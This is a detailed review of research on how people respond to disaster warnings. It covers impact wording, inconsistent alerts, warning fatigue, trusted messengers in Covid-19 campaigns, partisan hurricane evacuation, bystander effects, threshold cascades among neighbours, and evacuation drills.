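Impact text made no detectable difference to reported behaviour (p = 0.963). The trial was large enough to rule out all but a small effect, though it does not prove that the effect was zero. Judging by the spread of answers, the margin of error was about 0.14 points on the five-point scale, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The comparable effect in the hiking experiment was about 0.29 standard deviations, nearly three times that margin.

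Weyrich and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises because people in a real storm respond to fear, which a standard warning is enough to trigger. But *Do intentions indicate actual behaviour?* found no significant evidence of such a difference between field and scenario. One simpler explanation is that the hikers read a long list of dangers, including flash floods, landslides and toppling trees, while the app users got a few short phrases such as "falling of big branches". Another is that the imaginary thunderstorm was severe, whereas the trial had no wind in the app's top category.

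The behavioural analysis excluded people who thought the warning was irrelevant, which also limits the result. Impact text might work mainly by convincing people that a warning applies to them, and the analysis could not detect that because everyone in it was already convinced. But this is the right comparison for people who believe a warning and think it applies to them, and describing falling branches did not lead them to do more.

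Both groups received guidance, such as closing windows or avoiding forests, so the trial did not test whether guidance works. The respondents had installed a weather app and chosen to answer, and they were older and more often male than the Swiss population. They also reported their own behaviour. The trial therefore does not justify leaving impacts out of a hurricane warning for the general public.

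People reported stronger responses to severe warnings than to moderate ones. Those who read the warning during the wind or shortly before it also reported stronger responses than those who read it more than six hours ahead. Both effects were small, with severity explaining about 1% of the variation in behaviour and timing about 2%. Weyrich and colleagues take these effects as further evidence that fear drives action.

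The lead-time result is less persuasive than it looks. Lead times depended on when people opened the message and were not randomly assigned. The scale also gave 4 or 5 points for completed actions and only 2 or 3 for plans, and people with more notice were bound to have more plans and fewer completed actions. For example, someone who read the warning at breakfast and planned to cancel an evening bicycle ride scored 3, while someone who read it during the gale and merely drove more slowly scored 4.

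More notice may not always be better. Weyrich and colleagues cite an analysis of American tornadoes by Simmons and Sutter, in which warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced deaths, while longer lead times were associated with more deaths than no warning at all. Perhaps people with half an hour's notice go out to fetch relatives or try to outrun the storm. But violent, long-lived tornadoes may be easier to forecast and deadlier, so the longer notice may not have caused the extra deaths.

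### When two warnings disagree

In another of Weyrich's surveys, half of the respondents who had received warnings had got them from several providers for the same event, and just over half of those people said the warnings were inconsistent. A private weather app may show orange while the national service shows red, because they use different colour scales or different forecasts.

Weyrich tested the effects of mismatched warnings with a second imaginary scenario, a birthday barbecue beside Lake Lugano. The 1,195 participants in the analysis each saw two heavy-rain warnings, which either matched or differed in colour scale, content or both. The average intention to cancel was 3.88 out of 5 when the warnings matched and 3.56 when they differed in both colour scale and content. The wish to look for more information rose from 3.20 to 3.63.

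Some of that fall may have been sensible. Where the content differed, the second warning forecast less severe rain, which gave people a reason to keep the barbecue. The pair with identical text but different colour scales is a better test of inconsistency, because the forecast was the same. The intention to cancel still fell, to 3.70 (p = 0.031), though a five-colour map may have made the same rain look less serious than a three-colour one. These are small differences in what people said they would do about a barbecue, but they suggest that weather services could benefit from using the same colour scale.

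### Alerts that people switch off

Even a well-written alert can't reach someone who has turned alerts off. Warning fatigue is the loss of attention or patience that follows too many warnings, especially irrelevant ones. In a 2025 study by Sutton and Wood, practitioners and members of the public named relevance, frequency and content as the main causes of fatigue.

Some evidence suggests that fatigue makes people opt out of alerts. After a nationwide test of the alert system in 2023, a RAND Corporation survey found the highest opt-out rate in Texas. Sutton told Congress that Texas also issues the most AMBER Alerts, which concern abducted children, and routinely sends them to the whole state. A phone in El Paso can sound an alarm at night for a child missing in Houston, more than 600 miles away. But this is one state, and Texans may have other reasons for switching alerts off. Sutton acknowledges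 that nobody knows whether fatigue is why people opt out.

One agency's careless alerts can weaken everyone else's warnings, because a person who turns off alerts after a pointless message at 3 a.m. may also miss an evacuation order while travelling in another state. Missing-person alerts are a particular concern because they interrupt people without telling them enough to help. According to Sutton, 98% of these messages lack crucial information about who is missing, where to look or what to do if they find the person. State legislatures have created more than 40 named types, such as Silver, Purple and Gold Alerts, in addition to the two national ones, and the same name can mean different things in neighbouring states.

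Better wording would make an alert about a missing person more useful to someone nearby, but the alert would still wake everyone else. The Federal Communications Commission has approved alerts without the alarm tone, which would let officials ask for help finding a missing person without waking a whole state. It has also created a separate code for missing and endangered adults and children, but the code applies only to the Emergency Alert System, which uses radio and television, not to phone alerts.

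## Doctors' videos and other trusted messengers in the Covid-19 pandemic

It is unclear whether people who trust the sender of a warning, such as the sheriff in the wildfire alert, are more likely to act on it. The largest trials on this question date from 2020, when doctors, nurses and a Nobel laureate recorded appeals that went out to tens of millions of people.

### Expertise, honesty and shared interests

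Trust in a messenger has at least three parts. People may think that the messenger knows the facts (expertise), reports them truthfully (honesty), or shares their interests or identity. They may trust a messenger in one of these ways but not another. When a chemical plant leaks, the plant's engineer knows more about the gas than anyone in town, but residents may suspect her of playing down the danger to protect her employer. A neighbour loading his car to leave knows nothing about the gas, but he lives on the same street and has no reason to mislead them.

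A messenger's expertise and honesty should mainly affect whether people believe that the danger is real and that the recommended action works. They don't make it easier to miss work or a family dinner. A messenger who shares the audience's interests may do more to get people to act. Someone who already believes a warning is mostly deciding whether the sacrifice is worth it, and a person who faces the same sacrifice is a better guide to that than an expert who doesn't.

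Few experiments separate these qualities. In *The Effect of Racial Concordance on Patient Trust in Online Videos*, a randomised trial of videos about prostate cancer, Black and White adults both trusted physicians more than patients, and Black adults also trusted Black speakers more. Expertise and identity each raised trust, but the result does not show whether anyone went for screening. The review *Interventions employed to address vaccine hesitancy among Black populations* cites an experiment by Dhanani and colleagues in which Black participants were less hesitant about vaccination after a message that admitted the past mistreatment of Black Americans in medical research and described current safeguards. General safety information did not have this effect. The admission may have made the source seem more honest, but the safeguards could explain the result just as well.

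### Twenty-second videos before the holidays

In November 2020, as American infections rose quickly, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised people to stay home for the holidays. In *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors and nurses could persuade people to follow this advice. The clinicians recorded 20-second videos on their smartphones, and the researchers ran the videos as Facebook advertisements. The advertisements reached about 12 million users before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas, roughly three times per user.

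In the Thanksgiving script, clinicians urged people to stay home, and to wear a mask if they did visit anyone. In the Christmas videos, the clinicians said they were staying home themselves and gave a reason, such as the suffering they had seen in their hospitals, so viewers heard from experts who were making the sacrifice too.

Facebook published its users' movements by county, but states published infections by zip code, a smaller area. The researchers therefore randomised both counties and zip codes. They split 820 counties in 13 states evenly into a high-intensity and a low-intensity group, then showed the videos in three-quarters of the zip codes in each high-intensity county and one-quarter of those in each low-intensity county. Comparing the two groups of counties gives the effect on travel, and comparing zip codes with and without the videos gives the effect on infections.

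| Outcome, both holidays combined | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled in the three days before the holiday | −0.99 percentage points | −1.62 to −0.37 |
| Share of people leaving home on the holiday | +0.03 percentage points | −0.36 to 0.42 |
| Recorded infections over two weeks, starting five days after the holiday | −3.5% | −6.2% to −0.7% |

The travel figure is relative to distances traveled in February 2020. It understates what a full campaign might do, because the share of zip codes shown the videos was only 50 percentage points higher in one group of counties than in the other. If the effect grows in proportion to coverage, showing the videos throughout a county would cut travel by about two percentage points.

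The videos mainly advised people to stay home, but they had no detectable effect on whether people did so on the holiday itself. About 72% of people in both groups of counties left the 600-metre square around their home. Breza and colleagues point out that these people may have been outdoors or celebrating with families nearby. Some people seem to have still gone out but made shorter trips.

The fall in infections is harder to explain. At Christmas, videos appeared 3.5 times per user, and users watched at least 15 seconds in only 1.4% of those appearances, so at most one user in 20 watched most of a video. Perhaps a glimpse was enough, or viewers passed the advice on. Some people may also have worn masks, which would lower infections without affecting travel. Or the true effect may be near the low end of the interval, around 1%. The decline was not significant at Thanksgiving alone (2.7%,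 with an interval from a 5.9% fall to a 0.5% rise), but it was at Christmas (4.2%, from 7.3% to 1.2%). Chance differences between the areas don't obviously explain the decline, since infections had not differed significantly before the campaign.

Even a small effect on infections could justify a cheap campaign. In mid-November, the 820 counties averaged about 590 recorded cases each per fortnight, or about 484,000 in total, so a 3.5% reduction would mean about 17,000 fewer. Preventing one infection also protects the people that person would have infected. Evacuation has no such multiplying effect, because a household that leaves a flood zone does not reduce the danger to those that stay.

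The trial compared videos with no videos, so it cannot show how much the doctors themselves contributed. People who were not doctors might have done as well with the same script. The Thanksgiving script gave the speaker's name and title only after the advice to stay home and wear a mask, by which time most users had stopped watching. The campaign's effects did not differ significantly between Republican and Democratic counties, but the researchers had dropped 60 rural, strongly Republican counties before Christmas because some hostile comments made them worry about a backlash.

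### A Nobel laureate's text message

A trial in the Indian state of West Bengal came closer to testing the messenger's effect, because the comparison group also received a message. On 4 and 5 May 2020, during India's national lockdown, the phone company Reliance Jio texted its subscribers on behalf of the state government. Banerjee, Alsan and colleagues varied the text by postal area across a sample of 28 million subscribers, as they report in *Can a Trusted Messenger Change Behavior when Information is Plentiful?* In 1,085 areas, the text announced an appeal by "Nobel laureate Abhijit Vinayak Banerjee" and linked to a video of him. In another 129 areas, it announced an appeal without naming anyone and linked to a government website about Covid-19. Banerjee, an economist well known in the state, was also one of the researchers.

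Survey respondents in West Bengal said they had heard about the importance of distancing 20 times in the previous two days. Even so, 37% of those in the comparison areas left their village at least once every two days. Like people who hear an evacuation order and stay, many knew what to do but did not do it.

| Outcome | Comparison areas | Change with Banerjee's message | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
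| Fevers reported per health worker in three days | 0.28 | +0.23 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Respiratory symptoms reported per health worker in three days | 0.20 | +0.18 | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| Travelled outside the village | 37% | −7.4 points | 0.026 | 0.089 |
| Washed hands on returning home | 67.5% | +4.7 points | 0.044 | 0.089 |

The adjusted values account for the number of outcomes tested, since a study that tests many will find some significant by chance. After this adjustment, only the rise in fever reports is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

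Fever reports are also the most reliable outcome. They came mainly from the records of community health workers, and the interviewers did not ask these workers about the texts. The rise appeared within five days, too soon for the message to have changed how many people were ill, so more people were probably reporting their symptoms. Data on the other behaviours came from a telephone survey of current and former village council members. They are not typical residents, and they answered the handwashing question on behalf of a typical villager.

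Knowledge of Covid-19 did not improve significantly, and the number of close contacts did not fall significantly in the sample as a whole. The video's effect did not detectably depend on whether it stressed distancing or handwashing, or the risk to oneself or to everyone. People acted more but learned little, as one would expect if Banerjee's appeal prompted them to do what they already knew they should.

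Several findings cast doubt on this account. Only 1.1% of recipients opened the video. Handwashing rose by 8.8 points among people who did not receive the text because they were not Jio subscribers, but by only 1.2 points among subscribers, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the message spread by word of mouth, and an earlier version of the study, *Messages on COVID-19 Prevention in India Increased Symptoms Reporting*, reports similar effects on non-recipients. But conversations about Covid-19 became, if anything, less common in the areas that received the message. The difference in handwashing between the two groups may be due to chance, since chance differences are common when researchers split a sample.

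The trial also does not fully isolate the messenger's effect, because one group got a famous man's video and the other got a website. The researchers could not test a less credible speaker with the same script because the government insisted on using its most credible figure. BBC's *India coronavirus* describes an earlier Twitter experiment in Indonesia in which vaccination messages did better in a celebrity's voice than in the health ministry's. Celebrities rarely know more about vaccines than a health ministry does, so expertise is unlikely to explain that result.

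### Matching the doctor and the audience by race

Two American trials varied the speaker's identity while keeping the profession the same. In *Comparison of Knowledge and Information-Seeking Behavior After General COVID-19 Public Health Messages*, Alsan, Stanford and colleagues recruited 14,267 Black and Latino adults online in May 2020. Participants watched three videos by doctors who did or did not share their race or ethnicity. A comparison group answered the study's questions before watching anything.

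The videos reduced the average number of factual errors from about 0.6 to 0.46 out of seven. They did not significantly change how many of ten links to further information participants asked for. But Black participants who saw Black doctors asked for about 3.6 links, compared with 3.3 among those who saw other doctors. Latino participants showed no such difference. Asking for a link takes little effort, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone wore a mask or kept their distance.

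Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues (2021) ran a similar trial in August and September 2020 with 18,223 Black and White adults without college degrees, described in *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity*. The comparison group also watched doctors, who talked about exercise, sugar and sleep, so differences between the groups reflect the Covid-19 content and not the presence of a doctor.

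Participants who saw the Covid-19 videos made slightly fewer factual errors (2.1 out of ten, compared with 2.4) and asked for slightly more links. They were also willing to pay slightly more for a set of good masks ($14.58, compared with $14.07). This is better evidence than a stated intention, because participants could win a real voucher and the rules rewarded giving an honest price. A few days later, the researchers asked about masks, handwashing and distancing. The Covid-19 group reported 4% fewer failures to follow this advice, but the interval ran from 8% fewer to 1% more. About half the people the researchers tried to contact did not respond.

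The doctor's race made no detectable difference to knowledge or behaviour. This result is still compatible with the earlier finding on links. Among Black participants, Torres and colleagues estimated that having a Black doctor increased the videos' effect on link requests by 4%, with an interval from an 8% decrease to a 17% increase. That range includes the 8.5% increase that Alsan and colleagues had found.

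A health department with a limited budget can expect little from matching speakers to audiences by race, at least among people who volunteer for online surveys. These volunteers agreed to watch the videos, so the trials could not detect whether people are more likely to stop and watch a speaker of their own race. People who distrust doctors altogether may also be less likely to sign up.

### Hurricane Irma and the loss of trust

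Five days before Hurricane Irma reached Florida on 10 September 2017, Rush Limbaugh, the most popular talk-radio host in the United States, tried to persuade listeners not to trust the official warnings, saying that they spread panic to serve a climate-change agenda. Two days after that broadcast he hinted that he was evacuating, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Amid Unfounded ‘Hurricane Skepticism,’ Trump Voters Were Less Likely to Evacuate*.

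In *Political storms* (2020), Elisa Long, Keith Chen and Ryne Rohla used location data from 2.7 million smartphones in Florida and Texas to study hurricane evacuations. They estimated that 34% of likely Trump voters in Florida evacuated, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters. The gap persisted among people living within 150 metres of each other, who faced nearly the same wind and water. They found no such gap in earlier hurricanes.

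A phone regularly connects to nearby masts, which reveals roughly where it is. The researchers assumed that a phone's owner lived where the phone spent its nights. They counted the owner as an evacuee if the phone spent more than 24 hours at least 100 metres from home at some point between four days before the official alert and four days after it ended. Unlike the Shingu survey, this method does not depend on memory or on who answers a questionnaire, and it shows when people left.

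The phone data did not include how people voted, so the researchers inferred this from the 2016 results in each precinct, a small voting district. If 34% of Trump voters and 45% of Clinton voters left, about 38.5% of voters would leave a precinct that voted 59% for Trump, and about 40.5% would leave one that voted 59% for Clinton. A large gap between voters can appear as a small gap between precincts, and the researchers have to rule out other differences between those precincts. Comparing close neighbours removes many of these differences, but even neighbours may differ in whether they have a pet, a car or a relative inland.

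Location data also cannot show why someone left or whether they had heard Limbaugh. A work trip could count as an evacuation. The analysis used the National Hurricane Center's alerts rather than local evacuation orders, so some people who stayed may not have been told to leave.

Timing is the best evidence that the broadcast mattered. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the two groups left at about the same rate in the two days before it. The gap then widened to between 10 and 15 points a day, and was largest when Google searches for Limbaugh and the hurricane peaked. This is suggestive, but probably few people of either party leave a week before landfall, so an early gap would be hard to see. Other commentators and news reports also spread the doubts, and Scientific American reports that such commentators "may have been to blame".

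If the broadcast did cause the gap, it mostly did so by giving people a reason to think the danger was exaggerated, rather than by making it harder to leave. Restoring trust might bring their evacuation rate back to that of their neighbours. It would do less for likely Clinton voters, more than half of whom also stayed. Some of them were not in a dangerous place, and others perhaps had no car or nowhere to go.

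### When trust leads people to stay

Trust in the authorities can also be a reason to do nothing. Cabello's *Rumors during a natural disaster may facilitate greater evacuation* reports on a study of towns that escaped serious damage in a disaster. More people evacuated from towns where trust in government was low and social ties between different kinds of people were strong. During blackouts, rumours spread through these ties and encouraged people to go to shelters they did not need.

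In those towns, more trust would probably have spared people a pointless journey. But the same trust would be dangerous where officials had underestimated the flood or had not yet warned people. Someone who thinks "they would have told us" has a sensible reason to stay, but that reason is only as good as the officials' information. The study compares towns and did not vary trust experimentally, so it can't establish that trust kept anyone at home. Still, it gives some reason to think that trust makes people more likely to do what they believe the authorities want, including staying put, rather than simply more likely to act.

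More recent experiments have tested messengers in disaster warnings directly, but none appears to have observed whether people left or took shelter. Mattson and Adame showed 551 Americans 90-second videos designed to build trust in emergency agencies and encourage protection against extreme heat, then measured how trustworthy they found the source and what they thought of the risk. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 people in China, who trusted government warnings more than warnings from an AI system. Trust and protective intentions were highest when the two sources agreed. When the sources disagreed, participants tended to follow the more severe warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. In Weyrich's scenario, by contrast, a milder second forecast made people less inclined to cancel a barbecue.

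Errors in a warning may matter as much as who sends it. *To run or not to run* sets out an experiment to test whether people forgive an AI system's errors more or less readily than a person's. In it, 420 people in a disaster-prone community see a hurricane alert from one of these sources, with or without an error.

An agency can also try to earn trust after an alert. In *Are we safe yet?* (2025), participants who received a follow-up message rated the agency as more credible and transparent, and felt less fear and anger. Messages that explained how the emergency had ended or what to do next improved many of the ratings more than messages that only updated the alert's status. A county could send such messages at little cost, but the experiment did not test whether they lead people to respond sooner in a second emergency.

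## How the behaviour of other people starts or delays an evacuation

People under a warning also judge the danger by what their neighbours do, even without talking to them. The danger looks real if half the street has left by noon, but not if the man across the road is mowing his lawn.

### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) left male Columbia University students in a waiting room to fill in a questionnaire. Smoke then began to come through a small vent in the wall. The researchers watched for six minutes to see whether anyone would leave to report it. By the end of that time, it was hard to see across the room.

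| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | Someone in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone (75%), someone would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Of the students who sat with the actors, 10% reported it. There were only ten of these students, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference from the 75% of students alone who reported it (p ≈ 0.001).

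Students who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Latané and Darley argued that people in public hide their own alarm while they check whether anyone else is alarmed. Everyone then sees calm faces and concludes that there is nothing to worry about, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Students might also have left it to someone else to report the smoke, or feared looking foolish, but people don't readily admit to either reason.

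The experiment had no alarm or official message, so it mainly explains why people fail to recognise a danger. Someone who has read an evacuation order and believes it is in a different position, but spending an hour among neighbours who are plainly staying can weaken that belief.

Skeptoid, a podcast about popular misconceptions, contrasts the smoke experiment with a study of video recordings of real street conflicts. Bystanders intervened in about 90% of the conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more of them were present. The two results are compatible, although the podcast treats the second as a serious challenge to Latané and Darley. A fight is easier to recognise than a fire behind a vent. A crowd can also make it more likely that somebody helps while making each person less likely to. For example, if a lone bystander steps in 50% of the time and each of ten bystanders steps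 in 20% of the time, a victim with ten bystanders gets help 89% of the time. An evacuation differs because everyone needs to leave, while one helper may be enough to stop a fight.

### Cinemas, a theatre and a tunnel

In *En modell av det inledande utrymningsförloppet*, the fire researcher Nilsson (2006) based a model of the first minutes of an evacuation on an existing model of how bystanders come to intervene in an emergency.

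In *Social influence during the initial phase of a fire evacuation*, Nilsson and Johansson (2009) analysed evacuations of a cinema whose audiences did not know that an experiment was coming. They measured how long people took to recognise the emergency and to start moving. Their results suggest that people followed the example of others, especially those sitting nearby, and did so more when the alarm was unclear or uninformative. People who hear a voice saying that there is a fire and that everyone must leave have less reason to look to others than people who hear only a bell.

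An experiment in a Gothenburg road tunnel had a similar result. Frantzich, Nilsson and colleagues stopped 29 drivers and passengers behind a simulated car accident and fire, without telling them beforehand what the experiment involved. Several people started to leave before the alarm sounded, two and a half minutes after the first car stopped. Other people's behaviour appeared to influence both the participants' decision to leave and their choice of exit.

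These experiments recorded actual behaviour, but they give weaker evidence of why two people got up together. Galea, Deere and colleagues (2017), in *Evacuation Response Behaviour of Occupants in a Large Theatre*, studied an unannounced evacuation of 1,200 people near the end of a live performance in Kent. People's response times were related to how near they sat to an aisle leading to an exit, so two strangers in adjacent seats would tend to respond at similar times even if they took no notice of each other. Someone in the middle of a row may also have to wait for others to move.

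People do not always follow a crowd. *Use of immersive virtual reality-based experiments to study tactical decision-making* (2023) describes studies in which other people attracted evacuees, repelled them or made no difference. In one study, apparent imitation was mostly a response to crowding.

### Neighbours in a hurricane

People have days to watch each other before a hurricane. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of responses to actual hurricanes with 11 in which people said how they would respond to a hypothetical one. Official warnings, other people's behaviour, the expectation of severe personal harm, and living in a mobile home or a risk area all consistently predicted leaving.

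An earlier version of the analysis, in Huang's *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (2014), reports how strongly various factors correlated with leaving in studies of actual hurricanes. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Factor | Studies | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an official warning | 16 | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.42 |
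| Saw peers evacuating | 8 | 0.32 | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| Expected death or injury | 6 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Saw businesses closing | 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| Relied on peers for information | 9 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Intensity of the hurricane | 8 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

All eight studies found that people who saw their peers leaving were more likely to leave. If half of a town saw peers leaving and half of the town left, a correlation of 0.32 would mean that 66% of those who saw peers leaving left too, compared with 34% of the rest.

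Most people in these surveys nevertheless said they did not rely on information from peers when deciding. They may be wrong about their own reasons, a possibility Huang takes seriously. Their answers may also be literally true if they noticed an empty driveway but didn't ask anyone for advice.

In the studies of hypothetical hurricanes in Huang's analysis, people's intention to leave correlated more strongly with the storm's intensity (0.31 on average) than with official warnings (0.15). In actual hurricanes, official warnings had the stronger correlation. Perhaps people give a storm's category more weight in a hypothetical scenario than in a real storm because the scenario includes no neighbours. None of the hypothetical studies supplied a usable estimate for seeing peers leave.

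Most figures for actual hurricanes rely on people's memories, and those who left may remember their neighbours' packed cars better than those who stayed do. *Evacuation from Natural Disasters*, a systematic review, notes that relatively few studies follow people from before a disaster.

### Why influence is hard to measure

A bigger problem is that neighbours have a lot in common. If nearly everyone leaves a street beside a river and nearly everyone stays on a street up the hill, most residents have done what their neighbours did, but they could all have decided alone by looking at the river. Neighbours also hear the same siren and often have similar incomes and houses. If two neighbours do influence each other, each one's decision is both a cause and an effect of the other's.

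In a PreventionWeb account of their paper *How Social Ties Influence Hurricane Evacuation Behavior*, Metaxa-Kakavouli, Maas and Aldrich say that people with more connections beyond their family and close friends were more likely to leave vulnerable areas before a hurricane. Those connections might have persuaded them to go, but might also have offered them a spare room outside the storm's path.

Schmöcker, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Evacuation Decisions during the Great East Japan Earthquake*, tried to separate influence from shared circumstances among 10,384 survivors of the 2011 tsunami, who came from 41 cities. Their model gives each person a tendency to evacuate:

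> U = V + γF + ε

V covers the person's circumstances, such as whether they heard the warning, and the city's, such as how much of it flooded. F is the share of the city's respondents who evacuated, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly that share is associated with each person's decision. ε is everything the model leaves out.

When F is the actual share of the city's people who left, γ is 3.14. For someone otherwise as likely to leave as to stay, a ten-percentage-point rise in that share would go with a rise in the probability of leaving from 50% to about 58%. But F also reflects the effects of the flood, the roads and the time of the warning, so this estimate of other people's influence is probably too high.

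The researchers therefore first predicted each person's chance of evacuating from personal characteristics alone, and combined these predictions into an expected evacuation share for each city. They then used the expected share in place of the actual one. Because the expected share leaves out the extent of the flooding and the time of the warning, γ is less likely to include their effects. On a standardised scale, the estimated influence of the rest of the city fell from 0.78 to 0.30, about a third of the figure for having heard the warning (0.87).

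Even the 0.30 figure may reflect more than the influence of other people. In a city with good loudspeakers, more residents hear the warning, which raises the expected evacuation rate, but the city may also have better signs and shorter routes to high ground. The model explains little of the variation between people, partly because the researchers knew which city each person lived in but not where in the city.

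The survey also could not include the dead. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 residents leave each of two towns. The wave misses the first town, and a survey finds that 60% evacuated. In the second, the wave kills 200 of the 400 who stayed, so a survey of the 800 survivors finds that 75% evacuated. Although the same share of residents left both towns, a survivor of the second is more likely to have left, and so are that person's surviving neighbours. The same pattern would appear if neighbours had influenced one another.

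Schmöcker and colleagues write that each minute of delay in the warning meant that 3% fewer people evacuated and survived, but they get this figure by reading a standardised coefficient as a percentage. The unstandardised coefficient is about −0.01 in log odds, which implies a fall of well under one percentage point per minute.

### Ten people on a street

Small influences can have large effects, because each person who leaves may prompt another to leave. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this mechanism in 1978 in terms of a person's threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person does.

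Ten neighbours might each have a different threshold, the number of others they need to see leave before they go. If the thresholds run from 0 to 9, the first neighbour leaves without waiting for anyone. The second has then seen one person leave, so she goes too. The third leaves after seeing two, and so on until all ten have left.

If the second neighbour's threshold rises from 1 to 2, so that she wants to see two people leave before she does, only the first neighbour leaves, because nobody else has a threshold of 1. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number who leave has fallen from ten to one. On a third street, where everybody has a threshold of 3, people are more willing on average than on either of these, but nobody leaves. Ranking the streets by a survey of how willing people felt would therefore wrongly put the third street first.

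On the second street, one more early departure restarts the process, whoever leaves. If somebody persuades even the most reluctant neighbour to go at once, two people will have left, two more will follow, and the rest will then leave in pairs.

Early leavers also make the evacuation faster. Suppose people take five minutes to notice a departure and leave. On the first street, where people leave one by one, the last person leaves after 45 minutes. If the three most reluctant neighbours leave at the start, along with the one who needs no prompting, four more leave after five minutes and the last two after ten. If a tsunami were half an hour away, some people on the first street would still be at home when it arrived unless those neighbours left early.

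The number of departures it takes to make someone leave isn't fixed. People watch some neighbours and ignore others, and a frightening message may change their minds even if nobody else has left. They can only react to departures they see, so a household that leaves unnoticed at night doesn't prompt others to go. Evacuees can also go home because others are doing so, as may have happened in Shingu.

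*Binary Decision Process in Pre-Evacuation Behavior* (Wang, Luh and colleagues, 2025) models a group in which stubborn and open-minded people influence each other's opinions until they switch from staying to leaving, which delays the whole group. This is a simulation and does not show that real groups behave this way. *Collective Decision Dynamics in Group Evacuation* (2016) reports a laboratory experiment that varied the group's size, its decision rule, the likelihood of disaster and the space in the shelter. People who made good decisions alone did not reliably form groups that made good decisions, which is consistent with the idea that a group's response depends on more than its members' average judgement.

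### Telling people what others have done

An official who can't make departures visible can tell people that others are leaving. Such a message appeals to a descriptive norm, which is what people believe others do, not what others approve of.

Researchers at Chiba University in Japan tested mock emergency alerts that said, for example, that most of the area had already evacuated, according to Univ Journal, a Japanese news site about universities. Participants saw the alerts with pictures of a disaster and rated the need to leave. The researchers concluded that saying others had left was effective, but the study had only 20 participants, and none of them faced a real evacuation.

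A larger trial in Hiroshima Prefecture tested messages about heavy rain. According to *Evaluating the Effects of Nudge Messages to Promote Early Evacuation* (Kitano and Ohtake, 2022), the registration of a follow-up trial, 23.2% of the comparison group intended to go to an evacuation site, compared with 35.7% of those who read one of the messages. A reanalysis by the same pair, *The Heterogenous Effects of Nudges to Promote Early Evacuation* (Kitano and Otake, 2022, with Ohtake's name spelled differently), found that earlier work had understated the messages' effects by two to four percentage points. They still favoured messages about how one person's evacuation affects other people. However, the trial measured only what people intended to do in an imaginary storm.

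The message "if you go, others will follow" has a practical advantage over "most people have gone" because it can be true when hardly anyone has left, which is when an official most needs it.

Describing low participation can backfire. In an experiment at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, Robert Cialdini and colleagues put up signs asking visitors not to take the fossilised wood. Visitors stole about 8% of the marked pieces that the researchers had left on the path when the sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, and under 2% when it only asked them not to take any. The first sign was meant to convey the scale of the damage, but it also told visitors that stealing was common.

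Emergency agencies can easily make the same mistake. After the Kamchatka earthquake, a city could truthfully have told residents that only 18% of people in Shingu had evacuated and urged them to do better. Residents who had stayed would have learned that most people did the same. Similarly, a fire service might try to shame residents with a brochure saying that only one home in five has cleared the brush around it, but this also reassures the other households that they are in the majority. It would be safer to say that 40 homes on the ridge cleared their brush this spring, and to name the streets. The count has to be accurate, because residents can check it by looking at their neighbours' homes.

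### What an organiser can do

The evidence for arranging visible early departures is indirect. The cinema experiments and the hurricane surveys suggest that people respond when others leave, but the people surveyed may have left because they faced the same danger as their neighbours. Neither the experiments nor the surveys tested whether others follow when officials recruit people to leave first. An emergency manager could ask a few households on each street to leave in daylight at the first advisory and to tell the neighbours on either side. A tag on the door marking the house as empty would keep the departure visible after the household has left, but it would also alert burglars. Closing schools and offices early is another visible signal, which the authorities partly control.

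Early leavers will sometimes evacuate unnecessarily, and the evidence is mixed on whether this makes them less likely to leave next time. *Factors that influence an individual's decision to evacuate before a hurricane* (Mensour, 2024), a summary of the 2016 meta-analysis, reports that an unnecessary evacuation did not influence later decisions. In Huang's earlier analysis, four of the five studies found that people who had evacuated unnecessarily were less likely to leave, although the average correlation was only −0.06 and its interval included zero. Early leavers should probably be volunteers who know that most of their trips will prove unnecessary.

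Wardens suit buildings where people gather, such as theatres and offices. When nobody reacts, as in the smoke-filled room, a warden can stand up and tell people to leave. *Evacuation of a theatre exercise vs calculations* describes an exercise in which the fire curtain came down during a play, a recorded announcement gave the audience instructions, and trained staff carried out their duties. The auditorium was empty in 3 minutes 37 seconds. Nobody ran the same exercise without the staff, so their contribution is unknown. Everyone left through the normal entrance, so posting wardens at the other exits may help.

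There are good reasons to expect door-knocking to help, but little direct evidence that it does. A caller can confirm that the order applies to the house, answer questions and say which neighbours have already gone. The correlation of 0.36 for official warnings doesn't show how well door-knocking works, because it combines personal visits with every other kind of notice, including broadcasts. Door-knocking is also slow. A team that spends three minutes per house covers 20 an hour, so a district of 600 houses would need 30 teams to finish within an hour. With fewer teams, it makes sense to start on streets where nobody has left, since one departure there may prompt others.

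## Tsunami and earthquake drills tested by real events

In an evacuation drill, people see their neighbours leave before a real emergency. They also learn the route and practise setting off, so a siren or strong shaking may later prompt them to leave with little thought, much as an if-then plan might. Walking the route can also reveal problems with it. *Consciousness of Disaster Risk and Tsunami Evacuation* (Sun, Yamori and colleagues, 2013) describes how pupils in Okitsu, a village of about 1,000 people in western Japan, mapped their evacuation routes and found bridge piers in disrepair and a kindergarten very close to the sea. The kindergarten moved to higher ground in 2010.

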